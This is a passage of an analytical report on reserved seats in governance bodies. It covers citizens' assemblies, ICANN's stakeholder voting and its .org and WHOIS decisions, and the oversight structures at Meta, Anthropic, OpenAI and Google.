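The second convention, on the end of life, brought together 184 people chosen by lot. In 2023 about three-quarters of those voting supported some form of assisted dying. Parliament passed a law in July 2026, and the Constitutional Council, which can strike down laws, upheld it on 14 August with some reservations (RTL, *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions*, 2026). The law was published on 19 August. It still requires considerable preparation and should be put into practice in 2027 (Lombard, *Lois sur la fin de vie*, 2026). A companion law covers palliative care.

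The law on assisted dying matched the citizens' recommendation more closely than climate law matched the climate convention's. But this is weak evidence that the assisted dying convention changed the outcome, because polls had shown majority support for assisted dying long before it met. The convention may have made it easier for Macron to propose a law, but parliament then spent years debating it.

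### Who controls the agenda

Governments usually choose an assembly's subject, chair and budget, and they decide what to do with its recommendations. Courant, who observed every session of the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018, argues that this lets politicians steer the results. None of the eight subjects the government gave the earlier convention was about the economy, although Ireland was in an economic crisis. The convention chose two more subjects itself, including economic, social and cultural rights. The government rejected both of its recommendations on that subject.

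Organisers can also influence what members vote on. In the 2016 to 2018 assembly, an expert group proposed the speakers and drafted the ballots. When the assembly considered climate change, the chair and the experts rejected most of the ballot changes that members wanted. One member complained that the experts "have too much power on the ballot".

Members can still resist their organisers. When the government asked the convention about lowering the voting age to 17, members voted for 16. The later assembly won three extra weekends and moved climate change up its agenda. Lage and colleagues cite research finding that organisers and experts influenced France's climate convention but left members free to choose. These examples don't show how often members would have reached different conclusions with other speakers or a different ballot.

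Governments can also adopt only the recommendations they like. The Irish convention made 40 recommendations, and parliament never debated some of them. Voters can remove a government but not an assembly, which justifies letting elected politicians reject a proposal but not letting them ignore it. A government could promise to answer each recommendation publicly by a set date.

A government can also commit itself before it knows what an assembly will propose. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia promised to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its citizens' assembly proposed. In the referendum, 58% of voters backed the proposal, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed.

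## ICANN and the governance of internet names

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system. Its stakeholder groups help write rules that bind companies around the world, whereas governments can ignore most citizens' assemblies. ICANN is the best-known example of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, technical experts, civil society groups and governments make rules together instead of leaving governments to negotiate a treaty.

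Every computer on the internet has a numerical address, and the domain name system lets people use names instead. When someone types icann.org into a browser, their computer queries a root server to find the servers for .org, which direct it to ICANN's website. ICANN decides which endings, such as .org or .info, the root servers list. The organisation that runs an ending is called its registry. Registrars, such as the American company Namecheap, buy names from registries and sell them to the public.

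ICANN's power comes from its contracts with registries and registrars, because the names of a registry without a contract would not work for ordinary users. No government has given ICANN regulatory authority, and its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) forbid it to regulate what websites contain.

### Who chooses the board

The board has 16 voting directors.

| Who nominates them | Directors |
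|---|---|
| Nominating committee | 8 |
| Organisations that allocate numerical addresses | 2 |
| Managers of country domains, such as .fr | 2 |
| Registries and registrars of generic domains, such as .org | 1 |
| Commercial and non-commercial users of generic domains | 1 |
| Individual internet users | 1 |
| Nobody (the president sits automatically) | 1 |

Stakeholder groups also choose most of the nominating committee's voting members, so they influence half the board indirectly. Individual users have five delegates on the committee. Business users, internet providers and intellectual property owners have four between them, while consumer and civil society groups share one.

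Each of five world regions must have at least one director, and none may have more than five, not counting the president. This prevents North Americans and Europeans from filling the board, but a Kenyan registry executive counts towards Africa's minimum just as a Kenyan privacy campaigner does. Directors must act in ICANN's interests, not as representatives of whoever nominated them.

Government officials cannot be directors, but governments can give advice through a committee that any of them can join. If the committee agrees on its advice without a formal objection, the board needs at least 60% of its votes, or 10 of 16, to reject it. That is one more vote than an ordinary decision takes when every director is present.

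### What each group can block

A separate council, part of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), develops policy for generic domains. It has two houses, and most decisions need support in both. The contracted house has seven votes: three for registries, three for registrars and one for a member chosen by the nominating committee. The users' house has thirteen: six for commercial groups, six for non-commercial groups and one for another nominating committee appointee. The GNSO publishes the number of votes each action needs.

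| Action | Votes needed in both houses | Votes that suffice in one house alone |
|---|---|---|
| Request a report on an issue | 2 contracted and 4 users | 4 contracted or 7 users |
| Start work on a policy within the council's remit | 3 contracted and 5 users | 5 contracted or 9 users |
| Pass an ordinary motion | 4 contracted and 7 users | None |
| Pass a motion by supermajority | 5 and 9, 6 and 7, or 4 and 10 | None |

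No single group can block an ordinary motion. If all six non-commercial members vote against one, the six commercial members and the appointee still have the seven votes needed to pass it. But if the appointee sides with the non-commercial members, the motion fails. The same applies to the registries and registrars in their own house. In each house, the appointee, who represents neither group, therefore casts the deciding vote when the two groups disagree.

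Some policies that impose new obligations on registries and registrars need a supermajority. If all the non-commercial members oppose such a policy, it can still pass with the votes of the other seven members of the users' house and six contracted members. The non-commercial members can block it if two contracted members join them. The three registries can block it if any four members of the users' house join them.

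Registries and registrars have the most power when they agree, because any four members of the contracted house can defeat a motion that all thirteen users support. Nine users can start work on a new rule without any contracted votes, but they can't pass it. The companies bound by ICANN's rules can therefore veto new rules that would apply to them, unlike the industry governors on FINRA's board, who hold only 10 of 22 votes.

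The groups themselves think these rules matter. In 2016 ICANN's community gained new powers over the board, and the council had to decide how to use them. According to a drafting team's report (GNSO, 2016), representatives of business users, intellectual property owners and internet providers opposed using the existing voting structure. Under that structure, these three groups would need the appointee's vote to win in their own house whenever all the non-commercial members opposed them.

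### The price cap on .org

Until 2019, ICANN's contract for .org capped increases in the price the registry charged registrars at 10% a year. The registry is the Public Interest Registry (PIR), a nonprofit that the Internet Society, another nonprofit, set up to run .org. When the contract came up for renewal, ICANN's staff proposed to remove the cap and use the standard contract that already covered more than 1,200 newer domains. An economist hired by ICANN had concluded in 2009 that price controls on new domains would benefit consumers little. But .org was an old domain with millions of users, and a charity that changes its web address has to tell all its supporters.

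The proposal was very unpopular. ICANN's *Second quarter 2019 Archives by date* (2019) lists 3,326 messages about the .org contract. The Internet Commerce Association, a trade group that opposed the change, counted 98.1% of the comments as hostile, according to CircleID (2020). Many commenters used the association's online template, so the count is weak evidence of how many had studied the proposal. But some substantial organisations also objected. The association's *A Selection of Comments Submitted in Connection with the Renewal* includes a joint letter from NPR, the YMCA, AARP and others, which argued that nonprofits had invested in .org addresses expecting prices to stay capped.

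ICANN renewed the contract on 30 June 2019 without the cap, and did the same for .info and .biz. Neither the council nor the board voted on it. Staff had briefed the directors at two closed meetings that had no minutes. The chief executive then decided to go ahead, "consistent with the Board's support", according to a statement quoted by the trade news site Domain Incite.

Namecheap challenged the decision under ICANN's independent review process, in which outside arbitrators judge whether ICANN has followed its own rules. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022) found that ICANN had not properly explained why it rejected the public's objections. It also found that removing the cap was a policy matter that the board, not the staff, should have decided. The evidence included an email in which the staff member leading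 the negotiations called the cap a "potential hot topic" and gave this as a reason to delay one of the public consultations until after a board meeting.

Reserved seats had little chance to affect this decision, because ICANN treated the price cap as a contract term, which it negotiated with the registries while everyone else could only send comments. The outcome fits an explanation based on contractual interests, since the registries gained the freedom to charge more. Domain Incite attributes the decision to ICANN's own determination to simplify its work and stay out of price regulation. Because both sides had reasons to want the same contract, it is hard to tell whose wishes mattered more.

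A board vote would probably not have saved the cap. Directors had two chances to object before the renewal, and in November 2019 they rejected Namecheap's request to reconsider. Domain Incite's *Four big developments in the .org pricing scandal* quotes the board's reply that ICANN need not "accede to each request or demand made in public comments". After the arbitrators' ruling, a board committee reviewed the question again, and a November paper from ICANN (2024) recommended leaving the caps out.

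*Should ICANN staff be fired over the outrageous .org, .info, .biz* (2019), a critical blog post, says that a similar plan to abolish price caps failed in 2006 after an outcry. Public pressure apparently worked that time, so a large number of comments can influence ICANN, but nothing obliges it to give way.

Removing the caps has affected prices less than opponents feared. *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026) reports that PIR has not raised the price of .org since 2019. The for-profit registry that runs .info raised its price by 75%, from $10.84 to $19, but the old cap might have allowed this too, since six annual rises of 10% would have taken the price to $19.20. The difference between the two domains suggests that a registry's ownership has so far mattered more than the cap. Public anger may also have restrained PIR, and its contract still lets it raise prices later.

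Namecheap has run out of options for now. The arbitrators had no power to restore the price cap, and in 2025 a California court ruled that it could not force ICANN to negotiate over prices, according to Domain Incite. Namecheap dropped a second complaint that November. Neither .org nor .info had a price cap again by the end of July 2026, according to BTW Media.

### The sale of the .org registry

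Less than five months after the cap ended, the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. The sale would have turned PIR into a for-profit company and left it with $360 million of debt. PIR's contract required ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold.

The board refused the change of control on 30 April 2020. According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), it did so because the debt would have served the investors and not PIR's users, Ethos had never run a registry, and PIR would not disclose exactly how much each investor would own. The refusal was unusual, since ICANN routinely approves such changes, as Clarivate points out.

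Ethos had tried to reassure nonprofits by offering a Stewardship Council with a binding veto over changes to PIR's policies on censorship and users' data. But PIR's own board would have had to approve the council's members, so ICANN's directors still worried that the owners could capture it.

California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits based in the state, had been investigating the sale since January. On 15 April he urged ICANN in a letter to reject it and promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits. ICANN said his letter supported the refusal but "does not alone determine or require this outcome". On a mailing list for ICANN's non-commercial users, one member objected to ICANN describing the letter as "opinions" and called it "More like threat to sue" (Joly, 2020, *ICANN Board Withholds Consent for a Change of Control*).

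ICANN removed the price cap on .org domains in June 2019 despite objections from many nonprofits, then blocked the sale of the .org registry ten months later after many of the same nonprofits objected. The rules for choosing directors were the same both times, so reserved seats cannot easily explain the different outcomes. The California attorney general's power over ICANN is a more likely explanation.

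ICANN may have rejected the sale for reasons other than the attorney general's letter. The contract expressly gave ICANN a say over the sale, the debt was a new risk, and a sale would have been harder to undo than a price rise. The board had also spent months asking for more information before the letter arrived, so it might have refused anyway. Pennsylvania, where PIR is incorporated, had not yet approved the conversion. Public opposition may have worked partly through the attorney general, whose letter mentioned how many organisations and politicians opposed the sale. Associations Now's *ICANN Rejects Sale of .Org Domain to Private Equity Firm* (2020) credits both the nonprofits and the attorney general.

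### Access to registration data

Reserved seats had a clearer role in deciding who could see domain name owners' personal details. For years, anyone could look up most owners' names, addresses and telephone numbers in a public directory called WHOIS. Police and trademark lawyers used it to trace fraudsters and counterfeiters, while privacy campaigners pointed out that spammers and stalkers could use it too. ICANN's groups argued about WHOIS for well over a decade without settling the matter.

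The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, exposed registries and registrars to fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue if they published personal data unlawfully. Days before the deadline, ICANN's board adopted a temporary rule that let them hide most of the data. The rule could last only a year, so the GNSO council quickly set up a team to write a permanent policy. The team had a fixed number of seats for each group, including registries, registrars, commercial and non-commercial users, governments and security experts.

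The team's first recommendations, in 2019, kept most personal data out of public view. Business users and intellectual property owners voted against them in the council. These two groups have four of the thirteen votes in the users' house. The other nine are exactly enough for a supermajority if five contracted members agree. Non-commercial members wanted privacy and contracted companies wanted to avoid fines, so together they could outvote the groups that wanted more disclosure.

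The next stage covered how police, lawyers and others could request the hidden data. In 2020 the team proposed a central system for requests, but registries and registrars would still make most decisions about what to release. Several groups that wanted easier access objected, and the system was estimated to cost tens of millions of dollars. ICANN did not build the system, and in November 2023 it launched a simpler service that passes requests to registrars who choose to take part.

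European law best explains why public access ended when it did, because the same groups had failed to agree before the law threatened their members with fines. The seats help explain what replaced it. The law allowed several ways of handling requests, and the contracted companies' votes made it hard to adopt one that let someone else decide. The effect of those votes is hard to separate from that of the companies' contractual interests, since the companies would have had to operate any system and bear much of the legal risk.

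### Who has influence

For *Inequality and Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2022), the political scientists Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte surveyed several hundred people who take part in ICANN's work. Participants often saw large inequalities of influence, for example between people from richer and poorer regions and between fluent English speakers and others. Those who saw more inequality were only slightly less likely, if at all, to regard ICANN as legitimate. The survey measured perceptions, so it does not show who prevailed in particular decisions, but it does suggest that regional quotas for the board have not made people in the wider organisation feel equally influential.

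Equal numbers of seats at ICANN do not give groups equal time or expertise. Following a policy process can mean years of calls and documents in English. A registry can pay an employee to do this, whereas many non-commercial participants are volunteers.

Other multistakeholder bodies have similar problems. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), from the research organisation MSI Integrity, reviewed 40 initiatives that set human rights and environmental standards for companies. It concluded that they had not proved effective at protecting people from abuses or holding companies to account. Civil society organisations often had seats, but few initiatives gave seats to the workers and communities the standards were meant to protect. The review gives reason for caution about reserving seats for intermediaries, but it provides less evidence about what the seats changed, because nobody can observe how the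 companies would have behaved without an initiative.

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, divides power more evenly than ICANN does. Its members belong to an economic, environmental or social chamber, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, the votes are split equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones. A motion needs a majority in every chamber. If everyone in the environmental and social chambers supports a stricter logging rule but only 49% of the economic chamber does, the rule fails even though it has 83% of the total vote.

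Companies can block new rules at the Forest Stewardship Council much as they can at ICANN, but at the Council environmental and social groups can each do so too. At ICANN, commercial and non-commercial users share a voting house, and neither has its own veto. Despite the three vetoes, the Council's members agreed in 2022 to let some companies that had cleared natural forest after 1994 seek certification, provided they repaired the harm. Members of a group with a veto can still be dissatisfied with the results. Greenpeace International gave up its membership in 2018 because it thought certification was not protecting forests reliably.

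### The case for ICANN's model

Defenders of multistakeholder bodies argue that these bodies mainly help by preventing bad decisions, often by deterring harmful proposals before any vote. This is plausible, but stakeholder vetoes can also block useful rules. ICANN's most famous refusal also came from its board, after a state official intervened.

A stronger argument compares ICANN with the likely alternative. Until 2016 a contract with ICANN gave the US government a special role in overseeing the root. The US agreed to give up this role only if no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. Many defenders feared that such an organisation would let authoritarian governments use the naming system to censor the internet. On this view, reserved seats are valuable because they make it acceptable for a private body to run the system, even if they rarely change its individual decisions.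 The arrangement has kept governments from taking formal control, though California's attorney general and European privacy law show that governments can still strongly influence ICANN from outside.

The 2016 reforms also gave ICANN's community the power to remove directors and to approve or reject changes to its most important bylaws. The council used the second power in July 2026, when it approved changes to the rules for reviewing how ICANN runs the root, as recorded in the GNSO's *Approval Action Decision Amendments to Fundamental Bylaws Article 17* (2026). But removing directors would not have directly restored the price cap. Other checks have also weakened. Some regular reviews of ICANN's accountability are overdue, and in 2026 ICANN proposed temporarily suspending its duty to start them, according to CADE's *ICANN opens consultation on bylaw changes affecting oversight of key internet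 functions*.

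## Oversight bodies at AI companies: Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI

ICANN guarantees seats to several groups with a stake in its rules, but the best-known oversight bodies at AI companies mostly do not. Meta's Oversight Board comes closest to having a stakeholder quota, because each of its case panels must include someone from the region the disputed post affects. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the foundation that controls OpenAI reserve no seats for users, workers or the public.

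Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, not on whether Meta should release its AI models. It has published far more decisions than the oversight bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is the natural place to look for an effect of reserved seats.

### The regional seat on Meta's panels

Five members of Meta's Oversight Board hear a standard case. Under the board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), at least one must come from the region that the post primarily affects, and staff assign the rest at random, subject to availability. The bylaws define only seven regions, so a Kenyan could fill the regional seat in a case about Ghana. Every panellist must vote and a majority decides, so the regional member needs two more votes to prevail.

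The rule on gender is looser. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) tells staff to form case panels "ensuring gender diversity", but gives no number and describes itself as not legally binding. Its rules are stricter for panels that write advisory opinions on Meta's policies. These panels usually have five members, with no more than three of one gender and two from one region. In the *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019), Facebook promised only to "strive for" a diverse membership for the Board as a whole.

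These rules change the panels more if random assignment would rarely have met them. The Board had 21 members in December 2025. The table shows how often five members drawn at random would include someone from a given region.

| Members from the region, out of 21 | Random panels that would include one | Panels the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 76% |
| 2 | 43% | 57% |
| 3 | 58% | 42% |
| 5 | 79% | 21% |

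The regional seat matters most for regions with few members. If a region has only one, that person sits on every standard panel for cases about that region, unless they have a conflict of interest. The gender rule probably changes much less, because only about 4% of randomly chosen panels from a board of 11 women and 10 men would be all-female or all-male. The limit for advisory opinions, which allows at most three panelists of the same gender, would rule out 31% of random panels.

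The regional member is meant to add knowledge of local language and politics, not to represent the region. Women judges may similarly have known more than their colleagues about discrimination at work. The Oversight Board's charter (2023) requires all members to use "neutral, independent judgment", and anyone employed by a group that campaigns on Meta's policies must disclose it and sometimes step aside.

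The full Board must include members from all seven regions, but a board of 21 could meet that rule with 15 members from a single region. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, cites earlier research finding that members and leaders came disproportionately from North America and Europe. Of the 147 decisions Chala studied, 80 concerned only countries in the Global South.

Abolishing the regional seat would require changing the bylaws, which takes approval from both Meta and two-thirds of the Board's members. The gender rule has less protection because it is in the rulebook, which the Board's members and co-chairs wrote and can revise.

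### Whether the seat changes rulings

No published evidence links who sits on a panel of Meta's Oversight Board to how the panel rules. The Board keeps panellists' names secret for their safety, so outsiders cannot match members to decisions. Even if the names were public, the effect of the regional seat would be hard to isolate, because every standard panel has one, leaving no comparison group.

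Chala's study comes closest to a test. Among 72 cases that received a full review and a clear ruling, the Board overturned Meta's decision in 64% of English-language cases and 73% of the others. Neither this difference nor the one between the Global South and elsewhere was statistically significant. With so few cases, a test like this is likely to detect a difference between the language groups only if it is roughly 30 percentage points or more. Many cases also had no stated language, and Chala counted them as English.

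Similar overturn rates for Ethiopian and American posts would not show that the regional seat has no effect. Panels might treat the posts equally well because someone on each panel understands the context, or they might have treated them equally well anyway.

The Board's other procedures probably weaken any effect that a panel's membership has on decisions. All members can comment on a panel's draft decision, and a majority of the Board can send the case to a new panel, even if the first panel's regional member persuaded the other four.

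Some decisions depended on the kind of knowledge a regional member could supply. During Iran's 2022 protests, Meta removed posts containing the phrase "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". The Oversight Board read it as political rhetoric, and Meta changed its approach. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, reports that posts with the phrase then rose by 29% across the same Instagram accounts, pages and groups. In 2024 the Board objected to Meta's automatic removal of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", when it appeared near the name of someone Meta had designated as dangerous. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice, widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%.

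These figures are good evidence that the Board's advice affected what people could post, though events in the news may also have changed how often they used the words. They are much weaker evidence that the regional seat affected the Board's decisions. Panels can consult outside linguists, and the Board has received more than 11,000 public comments, so a panel with no member from the region might have reached the same conclusion about Khamenei with the help of a good translator.

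The Board could use its private records to learn more about whether a panel's makeup affects its decisions. Apart from the regional seat, it fills panels largely at random, so the number of women, or of members from the affected region beyond the required one, varies partly by chance. This creates a natural experiment similar to the rotation of judges on appeal courts. The Board could let researchers analyse the records without publishing panel members' names.

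### What Meta does with the Board's decisions

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. It applies the ruling to identical posts only if it decides this is technically and operationally feasible. Meta does not have to follow the Board's wider recommendations, such as changing a rule or telling users why a post came down, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

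The Oversight Board says that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives Meta's own total of 326 recommendations answered by the end of 2025. The 75% figure comes from the Board's data team, which uses its own method and asks Meta for proof. This makes it more credible than a company's report on itself, but the team still depends on Meta for much of the evidence, and a high figure reflects well on both the Board and Meta.

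As with France's climate convention, the percentage gives every recommendation the same weight. A single opinion contained 32 recommendations, about a tenth of the total. It concerned cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Some of those posts had stayed up for weeks or months while awaiting review. Meta later reported that the time to resolve 90% of cases in the queue had fallen by 96%. The Board clearly influenced that change, but some of the other recommendations counted as implemented may describe changes Meta would have made anyway.

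Much of Meta's business is outside the Board's remit, including private messages, WhatsApp, Marketplace listings and decisions on intellectual property. Meta's lawyers can strike ineligible cases from the shortlist, including those where a ruling might expose Meta to criminal liability, and Meta can refuse requests for information on several grounds. The remit has grown, and in 2026 the Board began a pilot to review Meta's decisions to disable accounts. Its co-chairs also comment on matters outside individual cases, and in October 2026 the Board issued a statement on Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings" and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

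Meta can change its policies without asking the Board for an advisory opinion, as it did in January 2025 when it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. In April the Board criticised the changes as hasty. Later that year Meta asked for its advice on extending Community Notes, the user-written notes that replaced fact-checking, to other countries. The regional rule could affect who advised on that expansion, but it did not affect the January decision, which no panel considered.

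Meta also funds the Board, through a separate trust. It appoints the trustees, who manage the money and formally appoint the Board's members. Meta cannot take back money it has already given the trust, so it cannot punish a ruling that way, but it decides whether to give more. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026 the Board's co-chair announced further funding, without giving the amount, in Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*.

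Sources told the technology newsletter Platformer about funding cuts that the announcement did not mention. They said that Meta had reduced the Board's funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might then stop paying altogether (*Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*). They also said that Meta had been referring fewer cases. The two sides were still negotiating, and one option was for the trust to create a new body that would serve other companies. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek had described the Board as existing "at the whim of its creator" in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024). The bylaws protect the regional seat from Meta while the Board exists, but they do not require Meta to keep funding the Board.

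### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created its trust to choose company directors. In describing the design in 2023, Anthropic argued that directors normally answer to stockholders, but AI could greatly harm or benefit people who have no dealings with the company. The trust was to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees elect their successors.

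Trustees thus qualify partly by having no financial stake in Anthropic, much as public members of a licensing board qualify partly by having no ties to the profession. No trustee seat is reserved for people affected by Anthropic's products, such as translators who may lose work to AI. The 2023 design did reserve a seat on the company's board for investors. Those who bought shares in that year's funding round or later would elect a director to represent their perspective.

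The trust appoints directors but does not manage the company, so it influences decisions indirectly. If the trustees think Anthropic should test a model for longer before releasing it, they need to have appointed directors who agree, and those directors have to win a vote or persuade the managers. Anthropic said it expected the trust to give the company's leaders a reason to take extreme risks seriously, not to intervene in everyday decisions. The trust may achieve this through its power to remove directors, even if it never uses that power.

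The trust's early appointees don't seem very different from directors investors would have chosen. They included Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. But a director's career is a poor guide to how they will vote on releasing a dangerous model, and the board's votes are private.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The preliminary prospectus in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares with very different voting rights.

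| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

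If the board has seven directors, the trust elects at least four and the co-founders can decide who fills the other seats. Public investors cannot elect a director without the founders' support, because everyone else's votes total only 49.9%. The trust's four directors could outvote the three chosen by the founders, but those three would have a majority if one of the four voted with them. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are co-founders and sit on the board.

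Class E gives employees some kind of formal vote but no quota of board seats, so it is much weaker than the right of German or Norwegian workers to elect directors.

### How stockholders could overrule the trust

The trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend its terms without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" for stockholders in case the trustees misused their position. The required majority would rise as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and the company's technology became more powerful.

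Critics thought the failsafe might leave the trust with little power. An online essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that Anthropic had not published the size of the stockholder majority the failsafe required. If a few large investors could reach that majority together, the trustees would have to avoid offending them, whereas a threshold requiring nearly every stockholder would make the trust much more secure.

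A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the company's charter as it stood before the share offering and found stronger protection than its author had expected. Anthropic could not remove the powers of the trust's shares while the trust held them. It also had to give the trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. These rules protect the trust's shares but not necessarily the terms of the trust itself. Stockholders who could rewrite those terms might be able to weaken the trust without changing its shares.

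The risk was still part of the debate as Anthropic prepared to sell its shares. Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, while noting that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement.

If the failsafe still applies and the founders' new share counts towards it, other investors cannot overrule the trust without the founders. But the founders would start with more than half the votes. If the required majority were 75%, for example, they would need only about half of the remaining votes to change the trust's terms. The trust would then be better protected against outside investors than against the people who run the company, whom its directors are supposed to supervise.

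The trust has replaced most of its five original trustees, whom Anthropic's board chose. Two had already left when Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, was joining, and thanked Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson for their service. Existing trustees must approve each new one, so a group that was not represented among the first five has no guarantee of a seat.

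### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later created a business to raise money. When it restructured that business in October 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. They agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
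- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require extra safeguards and can stop the release of a model.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not stockholders' profits.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, and within a year at least one other member of the Foundation's board also had to be off the company's board.

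Formally, the committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trust, because it can block a release rather than replace the directors who approved it. None of the conditions reserves a seat for users, employees or anyone else affected by OpenAI's products. The committee's first chair under the new structure, Zico Kolter, is a professor of computer science, so he brings expertise and some distance from the business.

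The Foundation was much less independent of the company. When the new structure took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others could not have used their full power over the company without dismissing themselves from its board. The fourth condition reduces this overlap but requires only two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board.

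OpenAI had already shown that a board with the legal power to make a decision may be unable to uphold it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many with an offer of jobs at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

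Employees had no reserved seats on that board, yet they did more to reverse its decision than a few employee directors could have by voting. Their motives were probably mixed, since many trusted Altman and many owned a share in a business whose value was at risk. The episode makes it hard to predict the outcome if the safety committee blocked an important model. Its order would be legally binding, but the same employees and investors would have a strong interest in getting it withdrawn.

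The attorneys general can press OpenAI to keep its promises, much as California's attorney general pressed ICANN over the sale of the .org registry. But they can also agree to change the terms. A critic told Fortune in June 2026 that OpenAI might ask for such a change if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Google's nine-day council

The choice of members can lead a company to dissolve a body before it has made any decisions, as happened at Google. On 26 March 2019 the company announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. One was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council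 on 4 April.

The council had no quota. Google picked every member, so each appointment looked like an endorsement by the company, and its employees treated James's appointment as one. A rule that let conservative organisations choose a member might have made it easier for Google to defend her place, though people would still have objected to her views. A rule reserving a seat for transgender people could have answered one complaint about who was missing, but the petitioners also wanted James removed. Since the council never met, nobody can say whether she or any other member would have changed what Google did.

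## Why some reserved seats change decisions and others do not

Google dissolved its council before the members could decide anything. The table covers bodies that have made decisions, including three kinds of body whose membership varied without a quota.

| Who is seated | Share of seats | Voting rule | Power of the body | Best study design | Did decisions change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women directors, Norway | About 40% of shareholder-elected seats | Majority | Binding | Companies inside and outside the quota, before and after | Probably: fewer layoffs, little else |
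| Worker directors, Germany | One third | Majority | Binding | Companies founded before and after a cutoff | Not on pay |
| Women village chiefs, India | The chief's post | Majority | Binding | Rotation, close to a lottery | Yes: spending followed women's requests |
| Scheduled Caste and Tribe village chiefs, India | The chief's post | Majority | Binding | Near-neighbours on the rotation list | No clear change |
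| Scheduled Tribes in India's tribal areas | The chief's post and at least half the seats | Majority | Binding | Villages on either side of a border | Yes: more paid work for the tribes |
| Women on hiring committees, France | At least 40% | Usually unanimous in practice | Largely binding | More and less affected fields, before and after | Probably, against women candidates |
| A woman on a US appeal panel (no quota) | One in three | Majority | Binding | Matched votes | Yes, on sex discrimination |
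| Black people in a Florida jury pool (no quota) | One or more | Unanimity | Binding | Chance differences between pools | Yes |
| One more woman on a US city council (no quota) | About one in six | Majority | Binding | Close elections | No clear change in spending |
| Community members, US research ethics boards | Often one in ten | Majority | Binding | Recorded meetings | Unknown |
| Public governors, FINRA | About half | Majority | Binding, under SEC supervision | None | Unknown |
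| Patients, US health centres | At least 51% | Majority | Binding | Comparisons between centres | Little sign |
| Elected plan members, US pension boards | Varies | Majority | Binding | Boards with long-standing seat rules | Yes: somewhat lower returns |
| Citizens' assemblies | All | Majority or consensus | Mostly advisory | Comparison with government plans | Recommendations differ, but perhaps not because of quotas |
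| Interest groups on ICANN's policy council | Fixed seats in two houses | Majority in both houses | Binding through contracts | Case histories | Probably, on access to personal data |
| Regional member, Meta's Oversight Board | One in five | Majority | Binding on single posts | None | Unknown |

Some of the best-designed studies found clear changes and others found none, so weak research alone cannot explain the pattern.

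### Whether the new members want something different

If new members want the same things as the people they replace, decisions should stay the same. US city councils are a good place to test this. Brito Rebolledo, Bruhn and colleagues collected the minutes of more than 40,000 council meetings (*Gender Composition and Group Behavior*, 2024). They compared councils where a woman had narrowly beaten a man with councils where a woman had narrowly lost to one, since luck largely decides very close races.

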